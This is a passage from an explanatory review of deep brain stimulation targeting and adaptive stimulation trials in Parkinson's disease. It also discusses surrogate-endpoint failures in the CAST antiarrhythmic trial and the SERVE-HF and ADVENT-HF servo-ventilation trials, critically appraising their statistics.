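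The 22% for distance is probably also too high, because the researchers calculated the target from the same patients they used to test it. A full map may still predict better than distance, but the gap is likely much smaller than 22% against 72%. The comparison also may not apply to the STN, because results from pallidal stimulation vary more. In this study, 28% of patients had worse movement scores after surgery.

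The researchers also used the map to search for better settings in simulation. The proposed regions did not consistently move towards the sweet spot, because the best reachable tissue depended on where each lead was. The predicted improvement averaged 50%, compared with the 16% that patients actually experienced. But the researchers used the same map to choose the settings and to predict their effect, so the prediction is not evidence that patients would improve that much.

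### A target based on patients' own ratings

A sweet spot also depends on which score researchers use to find it. *Patient‐Reported Feedback Suggests an Alternative Sweet Spot for Deep Brain Stimulation Programming* (Peschke, Dong and colleagues, 2026) maps one from patients' own ratings. The researchers tested 1,253 settings in 15 people with essential tremor who had leads in the ventral intermediate nucleus of the thalamus. Patients did not know the setting and had 10 to 15 seconds to rate its overall effect from 0 to 10.

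The highest ratings clustered in the upper part of the nucleus, and low ratings clustered below and behind it. Several earlier studies had placed the best location lower down. Peschke and colleagues suggest that stimulation at lower sites may cause unpleasant sensations that a clinical examination does not detect.

The evidence for the new sweet spot is weak. The sweet spot was not statistically significant in cross-validation, although the area with low ratings was. For patients left out of the map, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.29. The height of the contact on the lead explained only about 1% of the variation in ratings. The 1,253 tests came from only 15 patients, and neighbouring settings in one patient activated much of the same tissue, so the tests provide far less independent information than 1,253 unrelated tests would.

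Patients may also have been rating comfort more than tremor control. Their ratings were highest at 0.5 to 1 mA and fell as the current rose. A weak current is less likely to cause tingling or slurred speech, but it may not control tremor for long. In a short test, tremor scores with the best-rated settings and with standard care differed by only 0.92 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about −10 to 12, which is wide compared with an average score of 44.5 with the stimulator off.

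Maps for different symptoms can also differ. In an exploratory analysis of 23 patients in the pallidal study, the map for reducing involuntary movements correlated at only 0.14 with the main movement map. Gülke and colleagues found that the best regions for different symptoms often overlapped but were not the same. No single target is likely to be best for every symptom, so a patient who cares most about tremor may need a different one from a patient who cares most about stiffness.

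### What distance shows about a sensor-chosen setting

Distance is a weak way to decide which of two settings is better. Suppose distance and benefit are normally distributed, with a correlation of size r between being closer to the target and improving more. The chance that the closer of two randomly chosen settings is also the better one is:

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

The correlation of 0.30 from CLOVER-DBS gives a P of about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The 22% figure from the pallidal study gives an r of 0.47 and a P of about 66%. Both correlations come from comparing different patients, so they may not hold when comparing settings in the same patient.

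Small differences in distance are even weaker evidence, so the upward shift of the algorithm's contacts in CLOVER-DBS does not by itself show that those contacts were worse.

Distance is more useful as a warning. If a sensor-guided search chooses a contact well outside the STN when others lie inside it, the clinician has good reason to retest both locations. The sensor may have slipped, or the software may have misplaced the lead on the scan. The disagreement alone doesn't show which measurement is wrong, but a blinded examination at both settings could.

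Agreement between the sensor and the scan is somewhat reassuring, because a loose strap and a badly aligned scan are unlikely to produce the same mistake. It is less reassuring when both leave out the same symptom. If researchers built the map from ratings of slowness and the sensor also measures slowness, both could point to a setting that worsens the patient's speech.

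## What happens when a stimulator adjusts itself to a brain signal?

After a clinician programs a conventional stimulator, it delivers the same current all day. Adaptive deep brain stimulation raises and lowers the current according to a signal the implant records from the brain. In several small trials, people with Parkinson's disease reported feeling somewhat better with it than with constant stimulation. But most of those comparisons were unblinded, and both stimulation and medication change the signal the device follows.

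### From beta power to current

The electrodes that deliver the pulses can also record. They pick up the local field potential, the combined electrical activity of the nerve cells around the lead. Most current systems use its beta power, the marker of slowness and stiffness, which usually falls when treatment takes effect. The device repeats the same steps for as long as it runs:

1. It records the voltage between two contacts, usually next to the one that delivers the current.
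2. It calculates the power in a narrow band around the frequency where the patient's beta rhythm is strongest.
3. It compares that power with one or two thresholds.
4. It raises, lowers or maintains the current, within limits that a clinician has set.

*Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual controllers. A single-threshold controller raises the current when beta power crosses the threshold and lowers it when beta power drops back, quickly enough to respond to bursts of about half a second. A dual-threshold controller raises the current when beta power is above the upper threshold, lowers it when beta power is below the lower one, and holds it steady in between. It acts over minutes, so it follows the changes as each levodopa dose takes effect and wears off.

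For example, one patient in a Berlin study had thresholds of 105 and 270 in the device's own units, and current limits of 1.2 and 1.8 mA. A reading of 300 would raise the current towards 1.8 mA, a reading of 90 would lower it towards 1.2 mA, and a reading of 200 would leave it unchanged.

The first test was promising. According to *The somato-cognitive action network in parkinsonian gait dysfunction and closed-loop neuromodulation*, Little and colleagues tried beta-triggered stimulation in eight patients around the time of surgery. Blinded ratings of arm movement improved by 49.7% with adaptive stimulation and 30.5% with continuous stimulation, although the adaptive system was on for less than half the time. *Controlling Parkinson's Disease With Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* reports that adaptive stimulation improved ratings by 66% when raters knew the treatment condition and 50% when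 they did not. The blinded raters worked from video and could not score stiffness, which may explain part of that gap, but the gap is still a reason for caution about the unblinded trials that followed.

### Two weeks at home in Berlin

Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, programmed eight patients on a commercial dual-threshold system. The implant first recorded beta power for about two weeks under constant stimulation. The team then set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each patient's daytime readings, and the current limits at the lowest effective and highest tolerable levels. They adjusted the settings at later visits. Patients needed an average of 7.8 programming visits (range 4 to 13).

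Patients rated their symptoms on a phone up to six times a day, for about two weeks in each mode. One patient, who had only minor symptoms left, found the visits too burdensome and returned to constant stimulation before programming was complete. These are the results for the other seven, on scales from 1 to 9:

| Patients' rating | Constant | Adaptive | Group p-value | Significant changes in individuals |
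| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall well-being | 5.9 | 6.7 | 0.007 | 3 better |
| General movement | 5.5 | 6.2 | 0.058 | 3 better |
| Involuntary movements (higher is worse) | 3.1 | 3.2 | 0.99 | 1 better, 2 worse |
| Tremor (higher is worse) | 2.5 | 2.6 | 0.99 | None |

Well-being rose at least slightly in all seven participants. However, they all knew which mode was running and had adaptive stimulation last, after several extra visits with specialists. Their expectations and the extra attention could each have raised the ratings.

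The baseline may also have been worse than the patients' usual treatment. Before the baseline period, the team changed the constant settings in 7 of 16 hemispheres because the implant could not record with the old ones. Most of the replaced settings were complex configurations that clinicians had introduced to manage remaining symptoms or side effects. If simplifying them made some patients slightly worse, adaptive stimulation would have looked better by comparison.

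Six of the seven patients chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. The seventh went back because of persistent trouble walking, even though this patient's ratings of well-being and movement had improved.

### When the current gets stuck

At the first follow-up visit, the current was stuck at its upper or lower limit in 6 of the 16 hemispheres. One patient's current stayed at the upper limit on the right side for most of the day because beta power rarely fell below the lower threshold. Busch and colleagues raised the lower threshold from 110 to 250 and the upper threshold from 270 to 500. In three hemispheres, beta power also drifted over several days, so thresholds that worked one week could be unsuitable the next.

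Movement can disturb the recording too. Four of the eight patients had periods of involuntary movement even when the current was following the signal as intended. In one of them, a test in the clinic showed that the rise in "beta" during walking was mostly electrical interference from the movement itself. Involuntary movements can therefore raise the reading, which makes the device deliver more current, which causes more involuntary movements. The team used the signal from the less affected side to control stimulation on both sides of that patient's brain, lowered the upper current limit and made the device wait 3.6 seconds before responding.

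The reverse can happen when beta is weak. Benjamin Stecher, a patient who had championed adaptive stimulation, describes this in Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026). For several weeks, his current kept dropping to its lower limit during the day. That limit suited him during sleep but was too low for daytime activity. He became slower, his speech was more slurred, he froze more often while walking, and he had a few falls. He could not adjust the limits himself, so he switched back to continuous stimulation.

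This is one person's report, so it cannot show how often the problem occurs. Stecher attributes the drops to a weak beta signal, but other causes may have contributed to his symptoms. Still, his explanation fits how the controller works. A low beta reading normally means that a patient needs less stimulation, but a device that reads only beta cannot tell when the signal has faded and the symptoms remain. In that case, the lower limit determines how badly the patient is undertreated. The neurologist Alfonso Fasano writes in a note to the article that adaptive systems can do more than detect beta.

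### The ADAPT-PD trial

The largest trial of adaptive DBS, reported in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025), enrolled 68 people in the United States, Canada and Europe who were stable on continuous stimulation. The 30 people who tolerated both types of controller used each for 30 days, in random order and without knowing which was running. Another 15 tried one type. The remaining third dropped out of the analysis because they could not tolerate adaptive stimulation or their brain signals were too poor.

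The main outcome was "good time", the number of hours a day when medication and stimulation controlled symptoms without troublesome involuntary movements. Patients recorded this in diaries. The researchers compared it with good time under continuous stimulation, but the comparison was neither randomised nor blinded.

| Result | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients assessed | 35 | 40 |
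| Met the trial's goal | 79% | 91% |
| More good time than with continuous stimulation | 13 patients | 22 patients |
| Less good time than with continuous stimulation | 16 patients | 13 patients |

The trial's goal was easier to meet than the percentages suggest. Patients met it if they lost less than two hours of good time a day, a threshold the researchers set post hoc, and only half of them had to meet it for the trial to succeed. The result shows that adaptive stimulation seldom made things much worse for people who could tolerate it. If everyone who wasn't assessed counted as a failure, only about half of the 68 patients would have met the goal in dual-threshold mode.

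Evidence of an actual improvement is weaker. Koeglsperger and colleagues estimated an average gain of about 1.4 hours of good time a day, mainly with dual thresholds, but results varied by about 3 hours between patients. If adaptive stimulation were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 13 would occur about 18% of the time. The average gain is less likely to be due to chance, but it comes from diaries kept by patients who knew they were trying a new treatment. By comparison, starting DBS often adds 3 to 5 hours a day.

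Patients' preferences did not follow their diaries closely. About 45% preferred adaptive stimulation even though they had less good time with it than with continuous stimulation. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that these patients may have valued steadier symptoms or fewer side effects at particular times of day. Patients may also have liked the idea of a device that responds to them.

Of the 44 patients who continued with long-term treatment, 63% reported better movement, but quality-of-life scores did not change. The follow-up did not include patients who went back to continuous stimulation, so these figures probably make the adaptive system look better than it is.

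### How treatment changes the marker

Beta power explains only about 17 to 20% of the variation in motor symptoms between patients. A stimulator responds to changes within one patient, where beta power can also change for reasons unrelated to symptoms, including the treatment itself.

In *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson's disease*, Scafa, de Seta and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings from 35 people with leads in the subthalamic nucleus. Stimulation reduced power in the upper part of the beta band and in the faster gamma band, whether patients were sitting, standing or walking. Levodopa instead strengthened the movement-related changes in those bands.

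The researchers then trained software to recognise sitting, standing and walking from the brain signal. In 18 patients off treatment, it scored 66.5% on a measure that penalises both missed and false detections. When the same patients were on levodopa and stimulation, the score fell to 38.2%, barely better than guessing among three activities. Software trained on recordings from treated patients did much better during treatment but failed when patients were off treatment.

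A controller has a similar problem. Suppose more current lowers beta power by a third but barely reduces stiffness. The device would respond to the lower reading by reducing the current, as if the patient had improved, and the stiffness would remain. A finger sensor used to choose a fixed setting is less prone to this problem, because stimulation usually has to change how the patient taps in order to improve the tapping score.

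In the early experiments, stimulation stayed on for less and less of the time even though the researchers had not changed the threshold. This could be a sign of the problem, because stimulation may have suppressed beta more than it relieved symptoms. It is also possible that the benefit of earlier pulses lasted, so patients needed fewer of them.

### Would a movement sensor be steadier?

A July 2026 preprint by Liu, Yao and colleagues, including researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), proposes using motion sensors built into the implanted device. The preprint, *Device-embedded accelerometry complements neural signals for tracking parkinsonian motor states*, analyses over 1,900 hours of recordings from before and during continuous stimulation. It compares the implant's accelerometer and several brain signals with scores for slowness and involuntary movement from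 a separate wearable device. The accelerometer tracked symptoms better than the brain signals did, including when stimulation was on.

The preprint also offers an explanation for beta's weak link to symptoms. Total beta power combines a true rhythm with background activity that has no particular frequency. The two have opposite relationships with symptoms, so a change in one can mask a change in the other. Under stimulation, the rhythm also became less closely linked to symptom severity, while the background activity kept more of its link.

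The comparison probably favoured the accelerometer, because the wearable scores it was compared with were also based on movement. Resting could look like slowness on both sensors, and their agreement would then look like accuracy. A fairer comparison would use patients' own reports or blinded examinations as the standard. The recordings were also made during continuous stimulation, so they do not show what would happen if an accelerometer controlled the current.

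### A signal for each patient's worst symptom

Researchers can also choose a different brain signal for each patient. Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues (2024) did this in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, a blinded, randomised crossover trial of four men. PsyPost reports that each participant first named the most bothersome symptom that conventional stimulation had left untreated. The team then looked for brain activity that tracked that symptom while stimulation was on.

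The stimulator adjusted itself to gamma rhythms recorded from the subthalamic nucleus or the surface of the motor cortex. Some gamma activity synchronizes to half the stimulation frequency and remains detectable when stimulation suppresses beta rhythms. The device delivered less current while medication was working, to avoid involuntary movements, and more as the medication wore off.

Each condition lasted about a month. Oehrn says in Live Science's *Real-time brain stimulation slashes Parkinson's symptoms by half in trial* that adaptive stimulation halved the duration of patients' motor symptoms and improved their quality of life. The bothersome symptoms improved, and others did not get worse. This is stronger evidence than an unblinded comparison, and the month at home tested the signals the team had already chosen on new data. But four men are too few to show how often the method would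 work. Finding a signal for each patient also takes expert time and, for some, extra electrodes.

Energy use during waking hours rose in five of the six treated hemispheres. In ADAPT-PD, single-threshold stimulation used about 15% less energy than continuous stimulation, yet slightly more patients lost good time than gained it. Lower energy use can delay battery replacement, but it is a poor indicator of whether a patient feels better.

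### Stimulation that follows walking

Walking problems often persist when other symptoms improve, as they did for the Berlin patient who gave up adaptive stimulation. Adjusting stimulation to beta activity has had mixed results for these problems. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes a system that responded to the length of beta bursts. At 140 pulses per second, it improved walking and freezing (sudden episodes when the feet seem stuck to the floor) about as much as continuous stimulation did. At 60 pulses per second, both methods helped with walking, but neither improved the motor examination compared with no stimulation.

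Two trials in 2026 used brain signals to detect what the patient was doing. Neither device was designed to raise or lower its signal, so there was less risk of improving a reading without helping the patient. But either device could still change the current at the wrong moment, or make a change that didn't help.

#### Timing the current to each step

In *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease* (2026), Louie, Balakid and colleagues studied five people with leads in the globus pallidus and electrodes over the motor areas of the cortex. For each side of the brain, the team looked for a signal that showed when the opposite leg was swinging forward, and found one in all five patients. The device then varied the current within each step, between half and all of the usual amount.

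In the clinic, steps became slightly more symmetrical. Step length and timing also became less variable, but with five patients those changes were not statistically significant.

Only three people completed the home phase. One other participant lived too far away for the full test, and another's disease progressed until he needed a wheelchair. The three used continuous stimulation and two adaptive patterns: "ramp-up", which gave more current while the leg swung, and "ramp-down", which gave less. Each setting ran for 8 to 10 days, and neither the participants nor the assessors knew which was running.

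| Compared with continuous stimulation | Ramp-up | Ramp-down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls reported in diaries | Fewer (p = 0.047) | No significant change |
| Freezing episodes | No significant change | No significant change |
| Stiffness reported in diaries | Worse (p = 0.018) | Worse (p = 0.002) |
| Stride length | 0.9% longer | 4.7% longer |
| Step asymmetry | 2.4% lower | 0.4% lower |

The reduction in falls is the most important finding for patients, but it comes from two people, because the third did not fall in any condition. One of those two had rarely fallen on continuous stimulation and froze more often on both adaptive patterns. The estimate is also very imprecise, since the odds of reporting fewer falls were 4.35 times as high with ramp-up, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.07 to 20.22.

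Someone choosing a setting by stride length would have picked ramp-down, but the clearer reduction in falls came with ramp-up. Three patients are too few to establish that the two patterns differ, but the result shows why a longer stride is not enough evidence that a patient is safer.

#### Switching between sitting and walking

Scafa and colleagues used their recordings from 35 people to design a system that switches current when a patient starts or stops walking. They screened eight people for treatment and enrolled four, all of whom still had trouble walking with their existing settings. The best current for walking was lower than usual for two patients and higher for the other two. That current often made other symptoms worse, so the device used it only while they walked.

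Two of the four patients had already tried beta-based adaptive stimulation. One, who lacked a clear beta signal, stopped using the stimulation after a few weeks. The other was satisfied overall but overrode the device to get more current when he walked.

The team compared the new system with each patient's usual stimulation over two days of laboratory sessions, blinding patients and assessors where possible. Three patients' movements became more like those of healthy volunteers. The fourth froze on one of six attempts at an obstacle course with the new system, compared with all six on his usual stimulation. The team found no loss of benefit when it examined other symptoms.

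The implant could not run the full software. It followed a single frequency band, and an external computer worked out whether levodopa was active. Patients used the system outside the laboratory for only 17 to 41 minutes each. The trial measured walking and freezing but not falls, which would take weeks or months of follow-up to measure.

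## Have devices controlled their signal and still failed or harmed patients?

In the large SERVE-HF trial, a closed-loop breathing device cut breathing interruptions in people with heart failure by almost 80%, but more patients died with the device than without it. A later breathing device and pacemakers that speed up the heart also met their signal targets in trials. Those trials did not show the same harm, but some were too small to rule it out.

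### The drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

The best-known forerunner of SERVE-HF was a drug trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and people with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors could choose a drug by checking with a portable recorder that it reduced the number of extra beats. CAST tested whether suppressing these beats would prevent deaths.

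The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the main results. The researchers enrolled 1,498 people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. They gave 755 of them encainide or flecainide and the other 743 a placebo. They stopped the trial after following patients for an average of 10 months, because those on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were 3.6 times as common (1.7 to 7.9).

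The drugs had suppressed the extra beats. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, dangerous rhythms and episodes of poor blood supply to the heart were about as frequent in both groups, but they killed more of the patients taking the drugs. Both drugs block sodium channels, which slows the spread of the electrical signal through heart muscle. This can stop an extra beat, but in scarred muscle it can also sustain a fatal rhythm. This is a causal failure of the proxy, because the drugs lowered the count and separately made the heart more vulnerable.

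The researchers continued with a third drug, moricizine, in a trial called CAST II, but stopped that trial too, in 1992, after more deaths and cardiac arrests on the drug. The problem was therefore not limited to one drug, although all three block sodium channels. Evidence of harm in one type of patient may not apply to others. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the result too widely, to people with other kinds of heart disease whom CAST had not studied.

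### Why steadier breathing looked like a good target

In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly, or fills too poorly, to meet the body's needs. Many people with the condition also stop breathing repeatedly during sleep, either because the throat closes (obstructive sleep apnoea) or because the brain briefly stops sending the signal to breathe (central sleep apnoea).

Central apnoea in heart failure is a feedback problem. The brain adjusts breathing to hold carbon dioxide near a set point. When the heart is weak, blood takes longer to travel from the lungs to the sensors in the neck and brain, so each correction comes late and overshoots. Breathing then deepens, becomes shallow, stops and starts again in a cycle called Cheyne-Stokes respiration.

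Doctors measure sleep apnoea with the apnoea-hypopnoea index (AHI), the number of times per hour that breathing stops (an apnoea) or becomes very shallow (a hypopnoea). Patients with heart failure and central apnoea tend to die sooner than those without it. As with wearable bradykinesia scores, this association doesn't show whether the breathing pattern shortens life or is just a sign of a sicker heart.

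An earlier trial, CANPAP, tested continuous positive airway pressure (CPAP), which blows air through a mask at a steady pressure, in 258 people with heart failure and central apnoea. A review, *Sleep-Disordered Breathing*, reports that CPAP lowered the AHI by 21 events an hour, compared with a drop of 2 in the control group. Patients on CPAP also walked further in six minutes, and their hearts pumped out a slightly larger share of their blood with each beat. But CPAP did not extend the time patients survived without a heart transplant.

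Bradley, Logan and colleagues recount in *Adaptive servo-ventilation for sleep-disordered breathing in patients with heart failure* that the patients whose AHI fell below 15 on CPAP died or had a transplant at 37% of the control group's rate (hazard ratio 0.37, confidence interval 0.14 to 0.97). Researchers inferred that CPAP had failed because it left too much apnoea, and that a device able to eliminate it would save lives.

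This inference was weak because patients were not randomly assigned to respond to CPAP. Those who responded may already have had healthier hearts. They also had to live long enough to have a second sleep test, and The Hospitalist reports significantly more deaths on CPAP during the first few months. An analysis of responders could therefore leave out some patients harmed by CPAP.

Small studies of a newer treatment, adaptive servo-ventilation (ASV), had provided other encouraging but indirect evidence. They found improvements in the heart's pumping, patients' physical function and levels of a hormone that a strained heart releases, according to MDedge. No large randomised trial of ASV had measured survival before SERVE-HF.

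### How adaptive servo-ventilation works

An ASV machine looks much like a CPAP machine, with a bedside pump, a hose and a mask, but it has a controller that acts on every breath. *Sleep-Related Breathing Disorders*, a review of treatments, describes the control loop. The machine continuously measures airflow, or the volume of air the patient breathes each minute, and calculates a target from it. It pushes harder during inhalation when breathing becomes shallow, pushes less when the patient breathes too much, and delivers breaths itself if breathing stops.

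The controlled signal is airflow, and the AHI counts the times the loop failed to keep it steady. A low AHI shows that the controller is working, but it doesn't measure how the added pressure is affecting the heart.

### What happened in SERVE-HF

Cowie, Woehrle and colleagues (2015) reported the trial in *Adaptive Servo-Ventilation for Central Sleep Apnea in Systolic Heart Failure*. They enrolled 1,325 people whose left ventricle pumped out no more than 45% of its blood with each beat (a healthy one usually pumps out more than half). All had an AHI of at least 15, with mostly central events. Everyone received standard treatment for heart failure, and half were also randomly assigned to ASV. The patients' average age was 69, and more than 90% were men.

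The researchers asked patients to wear the mask for at least five hours a night. The goal was an AHI below 10 within 14 days, according to *Adaptive Servo-Ventilation and Central Apnea Associated with Systolic Heart Failure* (Shafazand and Badr, 2016). The treatment worked on that measure. The average AHI fell from 31.2 before treatment to 6.6 a year later, according to NEJM Journal Watch. It stayed at 6 or 7 for four years, according to slides from Creighton University's *Central Sleep Apnea* (2022).

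The clinical results after a median of 31 months were very different. The primary endpoint was the first occurrence of death, a lifesaving procedure such as a heart transplant, or an unplanned hospital stay for worsening heart failure.

| Outcome | ASV | Control | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary endpoint | 54.1% | 50.8% | 1.13 (0.97 to 1.31) |
| Death from any cause | 34.8% | 29.3% | 1.28 (1.06 to 1.55) |
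| Cardiovascular death | 29.9% | 24.0% | 1.34 (1.09 to 1.65) |

About one extra person died for every 18 assigned to the device. Cardiovascular deaths account for the whole increase, since deaths from other causes were slightly less common with ASV (4.9% against 5.3%).

The primary endpoint did not differ significantly between the groups, even though deaths did. This can happen because the primary analysis counted only each patient's first event. If a patient was admitted to hospital in month 3 and died in month 20, only the admission counted, so the primary result would not reflect any effect of the device on that death.

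ASV did not improve patients' symptoms or quality of life either, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Treatment of Sleep-Disordered Breathing With Predominant Central Sleep Apnea by Adaptive Servo-Ventilation* (2015). The distance patients could walk in six minutes fell in both groups, and fell further with ASV.

#### Could the extra deaths be a coincidence?

Death on its own was a secondary outcome, so the result needs some caution. But death is less open to interpretation than most secondary outcomes, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large in cardiovascular deaths (p = 0.006). The trial's sponsors included ResMed, which made the device and would have gained from the opposite result. ResMed's *SERVE-HF study*, a page for clinicians, describes the increased risk as "a true clinical finding".

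At the start, 19% of the ASV group were taking drugs for abnormal heart rhythms, compared with 14% of controls, so the ASV group may have included a few more high-risk patients. That imbalance is too small to explain the result. If people on those drugs were twice as likely to die as everyone else, the imbalance would raise deaths in the ASV group by only about 4%.

#### Who used the device?

Many patients did not follow their assigned treatment. Among those who completed the study, 29% of the ASV group stopped using the device and 17% of the control group started some kind of pressure treatment. The investigators therefore compared patients by the treatment they actually used, in an on-treatment analysis.

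The simplest analysis compared all periods on the device with all periods off it and showed no extra cardiovascular risk, but it was misleading. Patients who were assigned to ASV but never tried it had a particularly high death rate, which the device could not have caused. Sicker patients were evidently more likely to refuse the mask, so their deaths raised the death rate for the untreated periods. When the investigators compared only the periods in which patients followed their assigned treatment, the extra risk reappeared, slightly smaller than in the main analysis.

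Selection of this kind may also explain why earlier non-randomised studies favoured ASV. If healthier patients are more willing to wear a mask every night, those who wear it will tend to live longer even if the treatment does nothing for them.

The investigators found no sign that risk rose with hours of use, which weakens the case that the device caused the harm. However, they had only average use between clinic visits and did not know whether a patient had worn the mask on the day of death. Average use was also fairly low, at 3.4 hours a night after a year. The same selection problem could also have hidden a true effect of dose if the healthiest patients wore the mask longest.

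### Why did more patients die?

The SERVE-HF investigators proposed two explanations for the harm, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Treatment of Central Sleep Apnea in Heart Failure* (2015). The device may have harmed the heart directly by raising pressure in the chest, or removed a breathing pattern that was helping patients cope. Other researchers suspect that the way this machine set the pressure caused the harm. More than one of these explanations could be true.

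#### A breathing pattern that helps a failing heart

Some argue that Cheyne-Stokes respiration is an adaptation to heart failure. The deep breaths leave more air in the lungs, which might help the heart pump, and the pauses rest tired breathing muscles. The pattern might also restrain the sympathetic nervous system, which speeds up the heart under stress and is overactive in heart failure. Critics reply that experiments do not support these claims.

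If the pattern did protect patients, lowering their AHI would harm them, even though a low AHI without treatment is a good sign. In the earlier sum for a treatment's effect, b would be negative. If the pattern is harmless and the pressure does the damage, b is close to zero and the harm comes through c, the treatment's other effects. Both cases are examples of the surrogate paradox.

Tamisier, Pépin and colleagues tested part of the adaptation theory in *Effect of adaptive servo-ventilation for central sleep apnoea in systolic heart failure* (2023). They recorded sympathetic nerve signals to muscle in 40 SERVE-HF patients. If the breathing pattern had been restraining these nerves, suppressing it with ASV should have made them more active. After three months, average nerve activity was almost unchanged with ASV (43.0 bursts a minute before and 42.7 after). It fell from 47.6 to 44.6 in the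 control group, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

Among the study's controls, patients whose nerve activity fell appeared less likely to die of cardiovascular causes, as expected, but in the ASV group such patients were more likely to die. Some patients may have depended on the nervous system's extra drive and suffered when they lost it along with their usual breathing pattern. But the finding could easily be a coincidence, because a group of 40 contains few deaths, and splitting it by treatment and nerve response leaves even fewer in each part.

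#### Pressure in the chest

Blood returns to the heart partly because pressure in the chest is low. A machine that blows air into the lungs raises that pressure, so less blood returns to the right side of the heart. Fuller lungs can also squeeze the small blood vessels inside them, which makes the right side work harder. The same pressure makes it easier for the left side to pump, and researchers running small studies had hoped to exploit this. The balance probably varies from patient to patient. The Hospitalist suggests that the danger is greatest for people whose right ventricle depends on a good supply of returning blood and who already have high pressure in the lungs.

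The early deaths in CANPAP fit this explanation, since CPAP also raises chest pressure. The timing of the extra risk in SERVE-HF also fits, since it occurred mainly while patients were using the device. The lack of any relationship between risk and hours of use is weak evidence against it.

#### An older algorithm that may have pushed too hard

The machine in SERVE-HF always added some pressure as the patient inhaled, even when breathing was normal. Bradley and colleagues argue that this could have caused over-breathing, which removes too much carbon dioxide, makes the blood alkaline and lowers potassium. Those changes can trigger dangerous heart rhythms. Most of the extra deaths were sudden, which fits this theory.

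Direct evidence that ASV causes dangerous heart rhythms is missing. *Effects of Adaptive Servo-Ventilation on Nocturnal Ventricular Arrhythmia in Heart Failure Patients* (Fisser, Gall and colleagues, 2022), a substudy of 312 SERVE-HF patients, found no increase with ASV in abnormal night-time rhythms from the lower chambers of the heart. That weakens the theory but does not refute it, because researchers recorded only certain nights and could have missed a rare fatal episode. As in CAST, the number of abnormal beats also may not show how likely a patient is to survive a serious rhythm disturbance.

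Another substudy found a possible side effect that the AHI does not measure. With ASV, breathing problems disturbed patients' sleep less often but periodic leg movements disturbed it more often, and sleep improved only slightly overall. This may help explain why patients did not feel better, though nobody has shown that it contributed to the deaths.

### A trial of a different device

If the algorithm theory is right, another machine could suppress apnoea just as well without the extra deaths. A second trial, ADVENT-HF, provides some evidence on this. Bradley and colleagues started it in 2010, before the SERVE-HF results, using a newer type of ASV from Philips.

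The newer machine's minimum pressure as the patient inhaled was 4 cm of water, compared with 8 on the SERVE-HF machine. In practice, the extra pressure on each breath was about 1.6 cm of water lower for patients with central apnoea than for patients in SERVE-HF. The machine could also adjust itself to keep the throat open, so the trial included people with central or obstructive apnoea. Researchers randomly assigned 731 patients at 49 hospitals to ASV or standard care alone and followed them for an average of 3.6 years.

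The AHI fell from 43 to between 2.8 and 3.7, a larger drop than in SERVE-HF. The primary endpoint combined death, a first hospital stay for cardiovascular reasons, new atrial fibrillation or flutter (an irregular or very fast rhythm in the upper chambers) and a shock from an implanted defibrillator. It was about equally common with and without ASV (hazard ratio 0.95, 0.77 to 1.18).

Deaths are the most useful outcome for comparing the two trials:

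| Patients | Deaths with ASV | Deaths without ASV | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SERVE-HF, central apnoea | 34.8% | 29.3% | 1.28 (1.06 to 1.55) |
| ADVENT-HF, central apnoea | 25 of 92 | 36 of 106 | 0.74 (0.44 to 1.23) |
| ADVENT-HF, obstructive apnoea | 51 of 264 | 52 of 269 | 1.00 (0.68 to 1.46) |

Bradley and colleagues conclude that the newer device eliminated apnoea safely. Their data don't support so strong a conclusion for central apnoea, as they partly acknowledge by saying that the group was too small for a definite answer. The confidence interval ranges from a 56% reduction in the death rate to a 23% increase. With only 61 deaths in that group, the trial had about a 16% chance of detecting harm as great as that in SERVE-HF, so the lack of a significant increase is not very reassuring.

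The hazard ratio in SERVE-HF was 1.7 times the one for central apnoea in ADVENT-HF (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 3.0), so the difference between the trials is of borderline statistical significance. If the difference is real, the machine may be the reason, but the patients in ADVENT-HF were also younger and had milder symptoms.

Bradley and colleagues checked whether healthier patients explained the difference. In SERVE-HF, patients with the weakest hearts had done worst on ASV. ADVENT-HF showed no such pattern among people with central apnoea. They take this as support for blaming the older machine, but 92 treated patients divided into subgroups are too few to settle much.

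The results are also modest evidence against the theory that Cheyne-Stokes respiration protects the heart. The newer machine suppressed central apnoea at least as well as the older one. If suppression itself were lethal, deaths should have risen in ADVENT-HF too, but the estimate was a decrease. *The Intersection of Cardiology and Sleep Medicine*, a 2026 review, considers the older algorithm a possible cause of the earlier increase in deaths but says researchers still do not fully understand the mechanism.

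#### Why the low index did not bring longer life

ADVENT-HF gives clearer evidence of benefit than of harm. The newer machine almost eliminated apnoea while patients wore it. In tests one month after the start, they woke less often and spent more time in deep sleep. They also felt slightly better, by 2.8 points on a heart-failure questionnaire scored from 0 to 105 and by 1 point on a 24-point sleepiness scale. Patients knew which treatment they were getting, so expectation may explain part of those gains, but the measured improvement in sleep makes it less likely that expectation explains all of them.

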